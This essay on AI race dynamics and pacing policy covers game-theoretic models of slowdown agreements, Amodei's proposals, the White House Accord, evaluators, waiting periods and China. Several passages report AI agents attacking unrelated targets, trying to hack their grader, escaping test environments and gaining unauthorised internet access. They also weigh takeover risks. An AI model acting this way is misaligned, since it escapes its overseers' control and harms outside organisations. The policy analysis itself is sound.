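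Alignment researchers worry most about the accident in the last row. No customer has used the model yet, so none can complain. The victims may never learn where the attack came from, and the developer's insurance probably excludes the worst of the damage. Staff might know about the danger, but they would have to persuade their employer to delay a model that has caused no harm.

Developers share one strong reason to avoid such an accident. The nuclear industry suffered for decades after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and Trout thinks an AI equivalent could devastate the sector. Anthropic listed a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" among the risks to its business (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Most of the loss would fall on companies other than the one that caused the accident, so the risk does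 little to restrain a reckless developer. But it gives careful developers a commercial reason to support laws that bind reckless ones.

After a disaster that killed most of humanity, a company would have no customers to lose and no court would be left to award damages. These incentives can therefore reduce that danger only indirectly, if the precautions companies take against smaller accidents also work against the largest. Trout expects some overlap. The overlap would be smaller if a model behaved well until it was powerful enough to succeed in causing such a disaster, because its developer would have seen no smaller accident that gave it a reason to fix the model.

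## Agreements to slow down and what they would buy

Customers, courts and insurers do little to restrain a developer whose model might cause a rare but enormous accident. An agreement to slow down could do more, because a careful company would no longer have to fear losing to a careless one. But an agreement changes what companies do only if they can check whether the others are complying, and if a company that breaks the agreement ends up worse off.

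In the prisoner's dilemma between Alder and Birch, each company gets 3 points if both are careful, and a company that cuts corners alone gets 4. Suppose they agree to be careful, and that if Birch catches Alder cheating, Birch cuts corners too, which leaves each with 1 point. If Birch has a chance p of catching Alder in time, cheating is worth on average

4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 4 − 3p

This is less than 3 when p is above one in three. If Alder also had to pay a fine worth one point, p would only need to be above one in four. Without any monitoring, p is zero and the agreement changes nothing. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model face a similar condition. They can hold back together only if a breach becomes public before the company that cheats has gained too much.

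*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Each corresponds to something in this game. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Condition | What changes in the game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Alder thinks Birch is more likely to be careful | Outside inspectors report on both companies |
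| Shared upside | The 3 for joint care rises | Customers buy more AI because they trust the industry |
| Low exposure | The 0 for being careful alone rises | A careful company that falls behind keeps its government contracts |
| Low advantage | The 4 for cheating alone falls | A cheat pays a large fine |
| Shared downside | The 1 for joint carelessness falls | Any accident brings harsh rules for everyone |

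Trust does not help while cheating yields 4, because Alder would gain by cheating even a partner it trusted completely. Once cheating yields less than 3, the game is a trust dilemma and the outcome may depend on trust. Askell and colleagues recommended correcting exaggerated beliefs about an AI race, doing safety research jointly, opening development to more outside oversight and rewarding companies that keep to high standards.

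OpenAI made a different kind of promise in its 2018 charter. If a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A rival that believed the promise would have less to fear from being careful, because one of its strongest competitors would help it. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and faces no penalty if it decides that none is. In late 2026 it was still competing with every other frontier developer.

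### The case for slowing down in 2026

The most serious attempt at an agreement began on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, with outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not ask them to stop training models.

He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before supports his claim about speed, but it covers only well-specified tasks at one company. Researchers dispute how much of the acceleration came from AI.

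The second reason was the break-in at Hugging Face. In Amodei's account, OpenAI's agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. They hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet. The first reason makes the second more urgent, because faster progress leaves less time to correct such behaviour before it becomes more dangerous.

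Companies other than OpenAI have had similar problems. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has disclosed a testing incident.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023, when many researchers called for one. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so he thought researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believes that if companies had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and used it for alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

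His plan had three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Support came within hours. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work (Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). None of them named a speed. A company can endorse slowing down in general without giving anything up, and nobody can later show that it broke its word.

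David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show they had made "just another bid for regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The challenge was a fair test of sincerity, but Sacks ignored the reason for wanting an agreement, which is that a company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose by doing so alone.

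### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI build frontier models, and Nvidia makes the chips. Mascellino describes four layers of control that the companies said developers should set up:

- Controls that monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it getting into other systems.
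- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord creates no legal duties, though its text allows that governments might one day turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

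The auditors could make violations easier to detect, but they report to the company's own board. Unless the companies publish or share the results, Alder still can't tell whether Birch is complying. The Accord also sets no penalty for a breach and no limit on speed.

The first two layers depend on managers listening to their own staff. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that received such warnings directly might have acted on them, so the fourth layer could matter more than its description suggests.

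### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei committed Anthropic to his first step without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and finished models. Amodei considers this essential for checking any promise to slow down, because an outsider who sees only released models can't tell how fast a company is training the next one. He compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

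In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) says he thinks the comparison fails. Bank supervisors are there because the government requires it, and a bank that defies them risks severe fines. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill is in a weaker position. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If Anthropic's backers pay them well, they depend on people who profit from Anthropic's success. He expects something like the relationship between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

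METR's public criticism of Anthropic's August risk report is some evidence against him, since an evaluator that simply did what Anthropic wanted would be unlikely to publish it. But METR has no independent power over Anthropic. Anthropic controlled how much of the evidence METR could reveal, and Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company could not take away.

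To support an agreement to slow down, an evaluator only needs to be able to see a breach and be free to tell the other parties quickly. It doesn't need the power to stop a company. A contract could guarantee this, for example by letting the evaluator notify rivals that a company has exceeded a limit without revealing how. A law could also make companies pay evaluators through a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on the company it inspects for income.

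### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but objects that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. Under them, the government would require the whole industry to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Smaller companies have complained similarly about Washington's approach. In early August the largest companies met officials at the White House to end confusion over the rules for frontier models. This produced a voluntary framework, which the government kept private, so companies that can't read it can't tell whether it favours their larger competitors (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

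Audits favour large companies because much of their cost is fixed. If the required checks cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would earn that in under three hours at its third-quarter rate, while a start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend two-fifths of it on the checks. A revenue threshold like the $500 million in California's law largely solves this problem.

A speed limit, by contrast, restricts the leader most. If a company may not use its newest and strongest model for research, a rival whose best model is six months old loses nothing. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and says that following a federal AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits (Mowshowitz quotes both passages). An industry trying to capture its regulators would usually ask for the opposite. These positions don't prove that Anthropic's motives are pure, but they make regulatory capture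 a better objection to private rulebooks and costly audits than to a speed limit.

Competition law is a harder obstacle. America's Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products can look like a cartel holding back supply. A safety motive may not excuse it. In 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they had to ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe structures. Courts have good reason to be suspicious, because agreements to slow development can also delay safer technology. In 1969 the American government accused the country's car makers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled the case.

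Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse" and favour a different structure for safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies that agreed to do less research would save billions of dollars and have less reason to cut prices. But this is a stronger argument against a general exemption than against a slowdown, because if Congress limited the pace of development by law, the companies would not have to agree on anything. Until Congress acts, they can jointly ask for such a law and publish safety methods without agreeing to delay their products.

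### What the companies did in November

On 30 November, in his second essay, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and wider measures to pace the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or selling it. The government could block a model's training or release if it judged the danger to the public unacceptable.

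The most original part is the speed limit, a waiting period proposed by Amodei. A company that finishes a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. An agency could make the wait much longer. Meanwhile, the company could study the new model and continue its research with older ones. The alternative, a rule against all AI-assisted research, would ban ordinary work, since AI companies have used AI to write code and filter data for years.

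Acting alone, Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delayed the main training of its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI's delay in September, by contrast, came after an internal model had got around safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

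Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day, proposing shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which would change over time. Unlike a waiting period, a ceiling on ability would let a company go as fast as it liked until it reached the ceiling. The company would then have to stop until the ceiling rose. Everyone would need to trust whoever measured the models and decided when to raise the ceiling.

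None of these steps is legally binding. Anthropic can start training early, drop the waiting period or end the evaluators' access, and OpenAI can also change its mind. The laws in force in California and the EU do not limit the speed of AI development either. Anthropic could give its waiting period some legal force by writing it into the safety framework that California requires it to follow. The state could then fine Anthropic for a breach, though the company could still rewrite the framework if it gave reasons.

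### What the delays would buy

The AI Futures Project has used a computer model of AI progress to estimate how much these measures would delay two milestones, an AI that can fully automate AI research and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The delays in the table are the medians that Lifland reports.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
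|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By contrast, the model estimates that delaying one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It still seems odd that a 42-day delay would achieve so much less than a 14-day one.

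A waiting period before each new AI model can be used in research slows the process in which each model helps to build the next. Suppose four successive models each take the same amount of research, and each new model doubles the speed of research. The first takes eight months and the others take four, two and one, for a total of 15 months. With a two-month waiting period, researchers have to start work on each of the last three models with the older AI. They work at half speed for those two months and so lose a month each time, which means the fourth model arrives after 18 months. A two-week waiting period delays them by a week each time, or three weeks in total.

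This also explains why the delay is larger for the later milestone, which comes after more generations of models. Each waiting period delays progress by less than its full length, because research continues with the older model, but the delays add up.

Postponing one training run is a one-time delay, and Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods, so the run should start with better methods in January. The company mainly loses the help its researchers would have had from the new model during those weeks. If that help would have made research 5% faster for 42 days, the delay sets research back by about two days.

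The six weeks may still help more than the estimates of two or three days suggest, because those estimates measure only how much later the dangerous capabilities arrive and leave out how well prepared the company is when they do. Anthropic wanted the time for alignment and security, and a fault that it fixes before training won't be in the new model.

The estimates for waiting periods, however, probably overstate their effect. The AI Futures Project assumed that the longer one would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid it by making many small advances. The results also depend on AI being the main source of faster research. If extra chips matter more, as Tadepalli argued they do for Anthropic, a waiting period would achieve less.

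Even the generous figures fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for before models reach critical levels of capability. A 60-to-90-day waiting period would provide five months at most. To gain a year, the agency would have to use its power to extend the period, or the law would need other limits as well.

### Limits on compute and limits tied to evidence

Lifland prefers limits on the compute companies use for AI research and development. Amodei puts more hope in a rule that blocks a model above a given level of ability until its safety and security have improved to match.

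Inspectors can help check a compute limit by counting chips and measuring the electricity they use, which is an advantage, but they would still have to stop companies from relabelling capability research as safety work. A limit set as a percentage would also weaken as a company's total compute grew. After Dean and Larsen's cut in capability research from 66% of compute to 20%, a company whose total compute doubled every year would be using as much compute for capability research as before the cut within about 21 months.

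A limit tied to safety evidence would slow only developers that couldn't show their models were safe. But someone has to judge the evidence, and Lifland sees no way to avoid disputes over those judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

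The two kinds of limit have different effects on which design comes first. Suppose Alder needs 18 months of capability research to build the standard design, and Birch needs the same 18 months plus six months of safety work to build the safer one. If a compute limit halves the speed of capability research but exempts safety work, Alder will take 36 months. Birch will also take 36 months if it can do its safety work during the slower research. If it can start the safety work only after the research is finished, it will take 42 months and still be six months behind.

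A rule tied to evidence would give Birch an advantage in either case. Alder would reach the threshold after 18 months and have to stop until it could show that its system was as safe as Birch's. It might then adopt Birch's design, because that would be the quickest way to get permission. But if Alder could satisfy the regulator with a reassuring report, it would still finish first, and the public would wrongly believe that Alder's system was safe.

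The choice therefore depends on how well people can judge safety evidence. In a study by Baig and colleagues, even experts did not always agree on which of two safety proposals was better. Judging a finished model may be easier than judging a proposal, but it matters much more. A compute limit does not require anyone to judge safety evidence, so it could come first and give researchers time to develop standards of evidence that a later rule could use.

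### How much time different plans allow

A rule is useful only if somebody is willing to adopt it. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorted responses to misalignment by the political will behind them.

| Plan | Political will | Time it allows |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments reach a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race | Perhaps ten years |
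| B | The American government treats a longer lead for its companies as a top security priority | One to three years |
| C | The leading company will spend much of its lead on safety, but governments do little | Two to nine months |
| D | Company leaders won't give up their lead, and perhaps 10 to 30 employees take the danger seriously | Almost none |

The plans allow very different safety measures. Under Plan D, a small group of employees can add only cheap safeguards that don't delay the company, such as monitors that read a model's reasoning. Plan C gives a company time to audit a model, find a fault and retrain it a few times. Birch needs six extra months, which would use up most of a nine-month lead and exceed a two-month one. Under Plan B, a developer could finish a design like Birch's and test it properly. A system that needs new data and training methods, such as Bengio's Scientist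 AI, might need Plan A, unless it only has to guard other companies' agents.

Anthropic's steps in November look most like Plan C. If the six-week delay slows dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, Anthropic has given up much less than six weeks of its lead. That difference matters because American frontier companies are only a few months apart. The proposed law would move the country towards Plan B, although a single waiting period of 60 to 90 days would not provide that plan's one to three years.

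In Greenblatt's Plan C, the lead that matters is the one over companies less willing to spend time on safety, so even a partial agreement to slow down is valuable. If Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI and eight months ahead of the first company that refuses to slow down, an agreement with OpenAI and every other company in between gives Anthropic eight months to work with instead of two. In practice, the company that refuses may well be Chinese.

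### How far China limits a slowdown

Amodei says democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. He thinks those projects would neglect the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. He also fears that, even if nothing went wrong, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*).

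He estimates America's lead at 6 to 12 months. A five-month delay would fit within that lead, but the year or two he hopes for would equal or exceed it. His two positions are compatible only if America lengthens its lead or China also slows down.

Amodei wants to restrict chip exports to China while seeking cooperation on safety. He supports three bills in Congress related to these controls. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute, and that their main task is to avoid helping China catch up. A slowdown in America might also slow China. If Chinese companies learn from the answers of American models, they will have less to learn when those models improve more slowly. *America First* suggests that a slowdown among American companies would probably slow open models from the rest of the world, but calls this speculation.

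Sacks and others in Silicon Valley draw the opposite conclusion from the same lead. They think a slowdown would let adversaries without such qualms catch up, and Berkowitz reported in September that nobody in China seemed to be having similar doubts. This objection is strongest against a long slowdown by America alone, and has little force against a delay of a few weeks unless the lead is far shorter than Amodei says.

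Several researchers argue that racing would defeat its own purpose. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the winner could dominate everyone else. They argue that a race would make nuclear war and loss of control more likely and give safety research less chance to work, while cooperation could secure most of the benefits that the racers want. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing contradicts itself, because the assumption that makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes the race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming military power, a rival has strong reason to attack before it is finished, and its builder has strong reason to doubt that it can be controlled.

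Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, develop the argument about war. Each side can count the other's planes and missiles, but AI power is hard to measure, so both might enter a conflict expecting to win. A state might also fear that its rival's AI could soon find its submarines or shoot down all its missiles, leaving it unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would stop even a superintelligence from doing this. Rendall and colleagues reply that the fear alone could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

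They also argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint could start the race it was meant to win. This is an important point about governments, but it doesn't fully answer Amodei, because Chinese companies compete for customers whether or not their government wants a race. That competition could lead them to overtake American companies that had stopped.

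Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never explains what a Chinese lead would consist of. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other used AI in more factories, and a better test score doesn't mean a country can build more drones. By one set of estimates, America has more than ten times as many data centres as China. Governments should worry about specific gaps, such as being unable to detect or recover from cyberattacks. If this is right, America could accept falling behind on some general measures of ability as long as it kept up in defence. A very large lead could also provoke an attack instead of preventing one. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

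The AI Futures Project goes further than any of the companies. Lifland does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as America could without losing. He would also look for ways to slow China down.

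Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. The disagreement comes partly from different estimates of how hard alignment is. If careful engineering and an extra year are enough, a deal with China is useful but not essential, and a long pause mainly delays new medicines and other benefits. If alignment takes a decade, a slowdown short enough to keep America ahead only postpones disaster by a few months.

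They also disagree about how China would respond. A six-month American pause would use up half of a 12-month lead, or all of a six-month one. If China also paused in response, America would lose very little. If it didn't, America would have to negotiate from a weaker position or start racing again with less time for safety. A short pause with a fixed end date would test China's response while risking less of the lead than an open-ended one.

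A lasting deal would also need inspections. The two countries could count large data centres and their chips more easily than they could judge each other's models, which is another argument for compute limits. But inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets, and America would have to give up some of its technological lead. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. Neither government could use it to check how fast the other was training its next model.
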